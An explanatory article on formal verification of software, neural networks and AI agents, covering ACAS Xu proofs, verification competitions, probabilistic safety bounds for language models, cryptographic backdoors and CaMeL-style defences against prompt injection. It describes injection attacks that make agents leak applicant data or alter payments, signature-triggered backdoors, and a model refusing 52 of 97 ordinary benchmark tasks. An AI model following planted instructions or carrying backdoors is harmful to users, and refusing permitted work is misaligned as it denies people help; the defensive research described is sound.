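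The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no one could test them all. The limit is adjustable, but raising it requires generating a new statement and repeating the proof.

Some of the theorems cover more than crashes. A test for a compression library may compress data, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original. Proving that this test never fails also proves that the library can recover every input of the permitted size.

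Lim and colleagues report that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says this length is for a program of about 18,000 instructions and gives a total of about 180 million lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion, but 239 proofs of typical length would come to only about 143 million.

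The project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, and random testing is unlikely to find those. OpenNET mentions a bug in libexpat, a library that reads the common data format XML, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Where Claude had to patch a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, so people who still use the old one do not benefit from the proof.

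The theorems hold only within the modelled environment. They cover single-threaded programs that run on RISC-V with a fixed amount of memory and contain copies of all the library code they need. OpenNET lists faults that could still occur, such as those caused by running several threads at once, loading shared libraries at startup, or faulty hardware. Lim and colleagues add that generating the proofs still uses too many tokens for verification to become routine.

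### What a proof about one test leaves out

Lim and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that proving a fuzz test never crashes does not prove that the library never crashes when other programs use it differently. Developers write fuzz tests to find bugs efficiently, and a typical test makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library.

They illustrate this with a made-up library that lets a program open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. The reading function should never copy more bytes than are left, but by mistake it only limits each copy to the total size of the block. The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. Before the first read, the number of bytes left equals the total, so the test passes on every input. But if a program opens 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

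If p is the number of bytes read so far and t is the total, the invariant should be p ≤ t. It holds at the start, when p is 0, and a correct function preserves it by copying at most t − p bytes. The faulty function can go from p = 40 to p = 80 when t is 64, so anyone who tried to prove the invariant would discover the bug.

To cover such cases, Lim and colleagues replaced the fuzz tests with what they call verification harnesses, which use the input to choose which calls to make and in what order. The harnesses skip calls that break the library's rules, such as reading data after closing it, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. A proof that such a harness never crashes would cover every program that follows the rules.

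Lim and colleagues built harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. The original tests used 22.1% of a library's functions on average, and the new harnesses use 89.3%. In one networking library, pupnp, the share rose from 0.8% to 99.6%. A proof does not cover a function that its test never uses, though using more functions does not guarantee that a test tries them in every order. Lim and colleagues found further bugs when they ran the new harnesses as ordinary fuzz tests.

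The new claims are harder to prove. A fuzz test starts afresh each time and makes a fixed sequence of calls, which a prover can follow. A verification harness can make thousands of calls, each of which depends on what earlier calls left in memory, so the prover needs an invariant that holds between calls. Lim and colleagues released their harnesses as a challenge for others to prove. They left out two large cryptography libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and people could not properly review a harness that covered them all. Without that review, a proof that the library meets the specification would give little assurance.

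### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

Most people do not run these libraries on RISC-V. On 30 October 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a proof about a program for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover an entire run of such a program with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

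Moving to x86 makes even simple operations much harder to verify. When a program starts, glibc compares pieces of text using a version of the code optimised for the processor. On the processor that Zellic modelled, this code has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent code in musl, the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V. Glibc on x86 also typically executes about ten times as many different instructions before a program's own code begins.

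Zellic's proof, written in Lean, covers every run of one program from the moment Linux starts it. Any run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. Before that, a run may crash or get stuck, but the theorem still limits what the program can do, such as what it can output. The proof assumes one particular processor model, that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Like the programs in Anthropic's project, this one is single-threaded and includes copies of its library code.

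Others have proved more ambitious properties than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) described how AI agents from Google DeepMind verified code from the messaging app Signal as it runs on ARM processors, which most phones use. Without changing the code, the agents proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. A computer has checked the proofs, which have about 6.5 million lines, but they depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the security properties, and people have to make sure those lines are right.

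## Proving that a neural network has no bad output

To prove that ordinary code never crashes, you can read it and look for an invariant. There is much less to read in a neural network, because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters. A training program adjusts these until the outputs are good enough, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. But a trained network is an exact mathematical function. Once we define the permitted inputs and the bad outputs, "no permitted input gives a bad output" is a claim about a closed domain, and people have proved many such claims.

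### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers calculated scores for the possible actions in millions of situations and stored them in a table. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports that the table took up two gigabytes, which made it too large for flight control systems. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table, which need only 2.4 megabytes.

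Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system issues the one with the best score. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and how soon the aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

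Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proposed safety properties for these networks. One is that even if the previous advisory was "weak right", the network must output "strong left" whenever all of the following hold:

- The intruder is between 2,000 and 7,000 feet away.
- It lies between about 8 and 23 degrees to one side of straight ahead.
- It is heading in almost exactly the opposite direction.
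- The aircraft's own speed is between 100 and 150 feet per second, and the intruder's is at most 150.

This is a negative existential claim that no input within these ranges makes any other advisory come out best. The ranges contain infinitely many real numbers, so nobody can prove it by testing inputs one at a time.

### Working through the on and off cases

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function. The ACAS Xu networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

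ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each unit is either on, and passes its number along, or off, and outputs 0. Once you know which units are on, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so you can use simple algebra to determine whether a bad output is possible.

Take a tiny network with one input x and two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), whose output is y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose you want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four cases:

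| h₁ | h₂ | Possible only if | Output y | Can y exceed 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x ≥ 0 | x | No, since x is at most 1 |
| Off | On | x ≤ 0 | −x | No, since x is at least −1 |
| On | On | x = 0 | 0 | No |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | 0 | No |

This proves the property for infinitely many inputs. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so each ACAS Xu network, with 300 units, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

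Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues developed, avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities:

1. Assume that a bad input exists, and write down what would have to be true of it. The inputs must lie within the given ranges, and some advisory other than "strong left" must score at least as well.
2. Represent each unit by two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and give all the variables starting values.
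3. Look for a variable that is outside its limits, or a pair that breaks the ReLU rule, and correct it. This may upset other variables, so repeat.
4. If necessary, pick a unit and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases.
5. If all the conditions hold at once, the result is a witness, an input on which the network goes wrong. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists.

In practice many units never need splitting. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle.

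Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a network has a bad input is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a bad input is a short certificate that can be checked by running the network. It is as hard as anything else in NP because any logical formula can be turned into a network that has a bad input exactly when some values make the formula true. If a method were fast for every network, P would equal NP. And if NP and coNP differ, some networks without bad inputs have no short proof that they have none.

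### Propagating bounds through the layers

A faster method is to work out the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, without splitting the problem into cases. In the tiny network, x is between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ are both between 0 and 1, and y is between 0 and 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The upper bound of 2 would require h₁ and h₂ both to be 1, but h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 1 only when x is −1. Bound propagation misses this because it ignores that both units depend on the same input. The method is sound, since the true output always lies within the bounds, but incomplete.

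Better versions track how each unit depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. Even bounds of this kind, though, become looser with each layer of a deep network.

Most leading tools therefore combine bounds with cases, a method called branch and bound. As *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the tool first tries to prove the property from bounds alone. If that fails, it picks a unit, makes one subproblem with the unit on and another with it off, and calculates tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every subproblem. For five image-recognition networks, the paper reports trees of between 163 and 2,535 subproblems, far fewer than the number of on-off combinations.

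Results from a yearly competition show how much the splitting matters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools that split problems settled all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses only bounds in its proofs, proved just 54. When researchers first posed these questions, some runs took days and others never finished.

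### Running the network on every input

Jia and Rinard found a way to verify such networks without reasoning about their units at all. They round each input to the nearest of a few fixed values before the network receives it. If the rounding uses the values in the original table, the number of different inputs is:

32 distances × 41 directions × 41 headings × 4 speeds × 4 speeds = 860,672

If a network has few enough possible inputs, a computer can run it on every one and store the outputs. It can then check any property of the form "for inputs in this region, the output is acceptable" by looking through the list.

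The data behind the original networks was unavailable for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard produced a similar table with open-source software and trained two networks. The small one has five hidden layers of 50 units each, and the large one has seven hidden layers of 100 units each. For comparison, they ran ReluVal, a tool that propagates bounds, on the "strong left" property.

| | Small network | Large network |
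|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 seconds | 171 seconds |
| All 860,672 rounded inputs, any number of properties | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |

ReluVal used several processor cores, while enumeration used only one. ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, because it had many more units to analyze. Enumeration took only about twice as long on the large one, since it only has to run the network.

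However, the times are for slightly different tasks. ReluVal has to cover every real number in the region, whereas Jia and Rinard changed the system to round its inputs to the nearest table entry, so it no longer distinguishes most of those numbers. The table's speeds are 50, 100, 150 and 200, so the rounded network treats an aircraft flying at 130 exactly like one flying at 170. Its directions are 9 degrees apart. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which this kind of rounding still gave effective advice. The rounding adds about 2% to the running time.

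The last row of the table shows a drawback of replacing the advisory table with a network. Even on the advisory table's own grid, the small network gives a different advisory at about 27,000 points, and the large one at about 12,600. Enumeration can show whether any of these violates a stated property, but it would not catch a wrong advisory that no property forbids.

Rounding can also move an input near the edge of a region outside it. An intruder 22.8 degrees to one side falls within the "strong left" property, but the grid values on either side are 18 and 27 degrees, so the network receives the closer one, 27, which is outside the region. A proof has to include such grid points, as Jia and Rinard's definition requires. They timed this property on only the 60 grid points inside the region, but a check of the full grid can cover the rest.

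### Where enumeration ends

Enumeration works for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. Ten more inputs with 41 values each would multiply the number of cases by 41¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶. At the speed of the large network, checking every case would take about 370 million years.

Images are far worse. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, about the size of a small icon, has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each:

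256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸

Coarser rounding doesn't help much. If every pixel had to be pure black or pure white, there would still be about 10²³⁶ images.

The same calculation applies to a language model's prompts. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Someone could try all 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens. But there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and for a hundred tokens the number is:

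50,257¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Any proof about prompts of ordinary length must therefore cover many prompts with one argument, as bound propagation does for inputs to smaller networks.

### Rounding inside the network

Engineers often run networks with low-precision numbers, such as 8-bit integers, to save memory and computing time. Rounding the inputs made the ACAS Xu networks easier to verify, but *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) shows that rounding inside a network can make it harder to verify. An exact ReLU has two straight pieces, one for "off" and one for "on". Rounding turns the sloping piece into a staircase, which can have hundreds of steps even with 8-bit numbers, and methods that rely on straight lines become very slow.

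Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying low-precision networks is PSPACE-hard. The class PSPACE contains every problem in NP and, most computer scientists believe, harder ones too. But the hard cases in their proof involve numbers with enormously many digits. With 8-bit numbers, anyone can check a proposed bad input quickly by running the network, so deciding whether one exists remains in NP. The staircase better explains why such networks are hard to verify in practice.

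Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, though much more finely. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. If you then subtract 100,000,000, you get 0, but if you subtract first and then add 1, you get 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

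Many verification tools reason about exact real numbers and ignore the rounding in the program that people run, so a valid proof can have a conclusion that is false of that program. Henzinger and colleagues describe a 2020 example in which Jia and Rinard took an image-recognition network that a tool had proved robust to small changes in the image. They used tiny numerical differences to construct images within the permitted range that the running program got wrong.

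Some tools add a margin to their bounds to allow for rounding. Enumeration avoids the problem if the checking computer runs the same software on the same kind of hardware as the aircraft. Competition organisers also have to deal with rounding. They used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required every counterexample to obey the input limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case may still depend on the software that runs the network.

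### What verification tools can do in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 sets of questions in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, settled 94% of them. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Some of its results were:

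| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000 to 4,000 | Stays safe from every state in a bounded range | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Right advisory throughout a region | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to one image | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to one image | 45 | 0 | 36 |
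| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to chosen pixels of one image | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard a question about it will be to settle. The tool proved every property for VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, but each property concerns only slightly altered copies of one picture. A proof that the network still recognises a photograph of a dog after someone changes a few pixels does not cover a photograph of the same dog taken a second later. The controllers have a few thousand parameters at most, but the proofs about them cover every state in the range.

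Nobody has proved that a network recognises every picture of a stop sign. Besides enough computing power, such a proof would need an exact specification of which arrangements of pixels are pictures of a stop sign. People use neural networks for this task largely because nobody can write that specification.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one of the best such networks, which classifies small colour photographs into ten categories. It classifies about 57% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% that small changes to the photograph would not change the answer.

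The tools can be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect, often because a supposed counterexample did not work. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which finished second, gave none, although its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because the organisers notice it only if another tool finds a real counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. But the people who chose the properties had already removed any for which an ordinary attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT may be better at this kind of network,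 or it may have a bug. A proof log like those SAT solvers produce would settle the question, and the organisers hope to require such logs eventually.

### What people have proved about language models

To generate text, a language model repeatedly calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. The standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can produce any text, at least in exact arithmetic, unless its developers restrict which tokens it may choose. Without such a restriction, "This model never outputs a phone number" is false however well they trained it, and one can only hope to prove that a bad output is very unlikely.

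It is easier to prove things about small networks that process language without generating it. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerned classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that could help filter messages to a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user asks whether it is a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The people who set the questions generated many rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers. The task was to prove or refute that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and refuted it for the other 662.

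Even the 418 proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A user might also phrase the question in a way that nobody had generated, and the numbers for that phrasing could fall outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a form of bound propagation to all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It checks whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. At one size of change, it certified 54% of the samples with a factor of 1.5, but testing showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and testing found no errors in 450 cases from GPT-2 and a smaller model. Testing those cases can't rule out errors in others, so these certificates are weaker than proofs.

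Other researchers have obtained rigorous results about much larger models by fixing the prompt and studying the possible replies. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their method needs a checker, a program that decides whether a complete reply is acceptable, and works as follows:

1. Start with the empty reply, which has probability 1.
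2. Take the most probable reply that is still unresolved.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add all the longer replies to the list.
4. If it is complete, have the checker accept or reject it.
5. Repeat until the unresolved replies are improbable enough.

Suppose the accepted replies so far have a total probability of 0.70, the rejected ones 0.05, and the remaining 0.25 is unresolved. The probability of an acceptable reply must then be between 0.70 and 0.95. Unlike an estimate from random samples, this range cannot be wrong by chance.

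In practice the method is better at proving danger than safety. Finding a few probable bad replies is enough to prove that a prompt is risky. To prove that 99.9% of replies are acceptable, one must find acceptable replies whose probabilities add up to 99.9%, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. Wadhwa and colleagues looked for private information, insecure code and toxic language. Their main result is that they could certify as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method could. They also sampled prompts that wrap a request in hostile instructions and found, with 95% confidence, that for every model and task at least 42% of such prompts were risky.

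In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a search towards harmful replies and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of harm. A high total proves that a model is unsafe, but a low total can't prove that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful replies.

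For an upper limit they discuss ordinary sampling, which works much like testing a herd. If n random replies to a prompt are all harmless, one can be 99% confident that the probability of a harmful reply is at most:

1 − 0.005^(1/n)

For 1,000 replies this is about 0.5%, so a model that passed might still give a harmful reply to one in 200 people who sent that prompt. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In one test, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, with the same model and prompt.

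### Planted faults

So far the question has been whether training left a fault by accident. Someone could also deliberately plant a fault, called a backdoor, that makes the network misbehave only on certain secret inputs.

Ordinary tests can easily miss deliberately hidden faults. The 2026 competition included 60 questions designed to catch unsound tools, some with counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, which searches with a standard attack, found none.

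Cryptography can hide a fault much better. A digital signature is a piece of data that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose a bank buys a network that assesses loan applications, and the seller has built it to approve any application whose least significant digits contain a valid signature. The bank's testers would have to forge a signature to trigger the fault, so if the signature scheme is secure, they could test the network for centuries without seeing anything wrong.

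The testers might still notice the part that checks signatures by examining the parameters. But cryptographers have shown that for some kinds of network, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient method can tell a network with a backdoor from a clean one, even with full access to its parameters.

It follows that no efficient method can reliably certify that networks of this kind are clean. If an efficient certifier approved most clean networks but almost never approved one with a backdoor, its answers could be used to distinguish the two, which no efficient method can do. So an efficient certifier that almost never approves a backdoored network must also reject almost every clean one.

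Other kinds of evidence are still possible. A bank that trains its own network on data it trusts doesn't need to detect a seller's backdoor. A signature also can't hide a backdoor when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. Checking all 860,672 inputs to a rounded ACAS Xu network would expose any planted fault that violates a stated property, even without the key.

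## Restricting what an AI system may receive and do, and what it costs

A computer can run a rounded ACAS Xu network on every possible input because the network's designers let it receive so few different inputs. Developers of other systems can similarly restrict what a system receives and what it may do, and limit their safety claim to those conditions.

### Envelope, check and fallback

The general scheme has four steps:

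1. Choose an operating envelope, meaning the inputs, conditions and actions to which the safety claim applies.
2. Prove that the system meets its specification in every case inside the envelope.
3. Add a runtime check, a test during use that decides whether the current case lies inside the envelope.
4. Define a fallback, which is what the system does in any other case, such as refusing, stopping or handing over to a person.

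If all of this works, the system never violates its specification, even in situations that nobody foresaw. The proof covers the cases inside the envelope, and the fallback deals with the rest. The developers therefore get a claim about an open domain without having to list its members. The claim depends on four assumptions:

- The proof is correct, and the running system behaves like the model in the proof.
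- The check never admits a case from outside the envelope.
- The fallback meets the specification wherever the system might use it.
- The specification rules out the harms that people care about.

The assumption that the fallback is safe is easy to overlook, and it has to hold in exactly the cases that nobody has analysed. This is easier to achieve for a chatbot, which can refuse almost any request without breaking anything, than for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

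In an invented example, an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 92% fall inside its envelope. The check wrongly admits 1 in 10,000 of the others, and the assistant refuses any request the check rejects.

| Requests | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope | 920,000 | The assistant answers, and the proof applies |
| Outside, wrongly admitted | 8 | The assistant answers, but the proof does not apply |
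| Outside, correctly stopped | 79,992 | The assistant refuses |

The 8 unproved answers may still be harmless. If the assistant would mishandle 1 in 100 of the requests outside its envelope, it would make an average of 800 mistakes on them without the check and 0.08 with it. The second figure assumes that the 8 admitted requests are no riskier than the others, but the assistant may well mishandle a request strange enough to get past the check.

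The check can also wrongly reject requests inside the envelope. If it rejected 1% of them, another 9,200 people would go without an answer.

An attacker can keep trying, which raises the chance that one attempt gets past the check. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

Some checks can be exact. Software can check whether an aircraft is within the region covered by a proof about ACAS Xu by comparing five numbers with their limits, though the sensors could still be wrong. It is much harder to check whether a message to a furniture shop's chatbot is about furniture. A classifier that gives one verdict on the whole message may admit an unrelated request because the customer also asked about a sofa. But software can detect exactly when the chatbot is about to cancel an order, so it is often easier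 to restrict a system's actions than its inputs.

### Six restrictions on AI agents

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions it finds there as if its user had given them. Attackers plant such instructions on purpose, which is called prompt injection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against it. They propose restricting agents so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger any harmful action.

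They describe six ways of working towards this:

| Restriction | What planted text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from a fixed list of actions, and never read the results | Nothing, since the agent does not read it | Any request the developers did not foresee |
| Fix the steps before reading anything | Change the content a step uses, such as the body of an email | Choosing the next step in light of the last result |
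| Give each document to a separate model that can only answer yes or no | Change the answer about its own document | Tasks that do not split into separate pieces |
| Let one model plan without reading the text, and another read it without using tools | Change what the reading model returns | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Write a complete program, then run it on the untrusted data | Change the data the program handles | Looking at the results and deciding to try something else |
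| Delete the user's message before writing the reply | Influence the action taken before the deletion | Replies that respond to the details of the message |

Deleting the user's message protects against users who are hostile or who have pasted in something hostile. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a huge discount. The chatbot can turn the request into a database search, delete the customer's message and write its reply from the search results.

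Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several of these restrictions for an assistant that organises computer files. If it can only pick from a list of commands, planted text cannot affect it, but the developers have to write every command in advance. The assistant also loses most of its ability to find files from a loose description, which is the main reason to use a language model here.

If the assistant instead commits to searching for and moving files, it can do more, but a planted instruction could still make it move private files to a public folder, even though each command looks harmless on its own. Using a separate model for each file is safer, because a hostile file can then affect only what happens to that file.

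### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025, which writes a complete program before reading any untrusted data and tracks who may see which data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database where someone has planted an instruction to email the applicants' details to a stranger.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the database. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
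2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the records without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary. The planted instruction may fool this model, but all it can do is return text.
4. The interpreter keeps a label on each piece of data that records where it came from and who may read it. Before using a tool, it compares these labels with a security policy. For example, the policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to see it.

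The program contains no step that emails a stranger, so the planted instruction cannot make it send such an email. This holds for any text in the database, without anyone having to list the possible texts, because the planning model receives the same input whatever the database contains.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can use tools only in ways laid out in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. If the plan has branches, untrusted data may determine which branch the agent takes but cannot add a new one.

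That leaves several gaps in what CaMeL guarantees. The summary might be false, because the model that wrote it read hostile text. Planted text might also steer the agent towards the worst branch in its plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that the design also trusts the user's request, which may contain something the user copied from an attacker.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that the labels can also fail. Suppose a program starts with a public note that an account balance is low, and replaces the note if the balance is high. CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the program replaces it. If the balance is low, the note stays public, and anyone who receives it learns that the balance is low.

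Garby and colleagues add that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its labels always work. They designed a programming language for agents and proved in Lean that the language's labels always work. In any program written in it, untrusted data cannot influence protected results unless the program explicitly allows it, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

### How many tasks CaMeL can still do

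AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving office software, the chat service Slack, banking and travel, along with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. According to Tallam and Miller, an early version of CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. Other researchers later found in their own tests that the result depends heavily on the model and the security policy.

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for five models. They divided each task among several cooperating agents and switched off the security policies, so only the fixed plans protected the agents.

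| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | Attacks that worked with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

The two strongest models lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because they are better at planning for results they cannot see. Claude Fable 5's scores are low mainly because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it recognised a test built around attacks. Of the other 45, it solved 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

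GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed, as some did against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL is still useful because its guarantee about the plan also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Switching on the security policies reduces task success much more. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 attempts without the policies and 18 of 48 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, successes fell from 34 to 18. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished.

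Two other tests of CaMeL, on all 97 tasks, had similar results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version solved 29 tasks and resisted all 629 attacks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved about 30% of the tasks and that no attacks succeeded.

Some of these tasks are impossible under a strict policy. If a user asks an agent to read a bill and pay it, the payment details have to come from the bill, which is untrusted. Garby and colleagues let their agent approve such uses of data in advance, while writing its program. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent succeeded in 36 of 48 attempts with this option and 30 without it.

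Only two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from cannot prevent this, because genuine and fraudulent payment details come from the same file. Removing the option to approve data blocks the attack but also stops the agent from paying real bills this way.

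### Secure agents that are insecure together

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all exploited messages between agents. When one agent passes work to another, the second treats the message as a request from its user. If the first agent copies untrusted text into the message, the second agent's planning model reads that text and may add a harmful step to its plan.

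Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with the job applicants. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each of them, and the first two followed their plans exactly. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the third, which emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well as to Julie.

They also proved that whenever agents can freely pass tool results to one another as instructions, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan. So proving that each agent is secure does not prove that the whole system is.

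Their solution sends instructions and data separately, and has the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped all the attacks in their tests but further reduced the share of tasks completed, from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

Fixed plans work best when the planner knows what kinds of result to expect. It can predict much less when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because a button may have moved or a pop-up may cover it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write a branch for each situation it could foresee.

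On average, a plan for AgentDojo has 52 lines and uses tools about 5 times, while a plan for operating a computer has 213 lines and uses them about 41 times. Roughly half the steps are there only in case something goes wrong. Protecting the agent this way used 1.88 times as many tokens.

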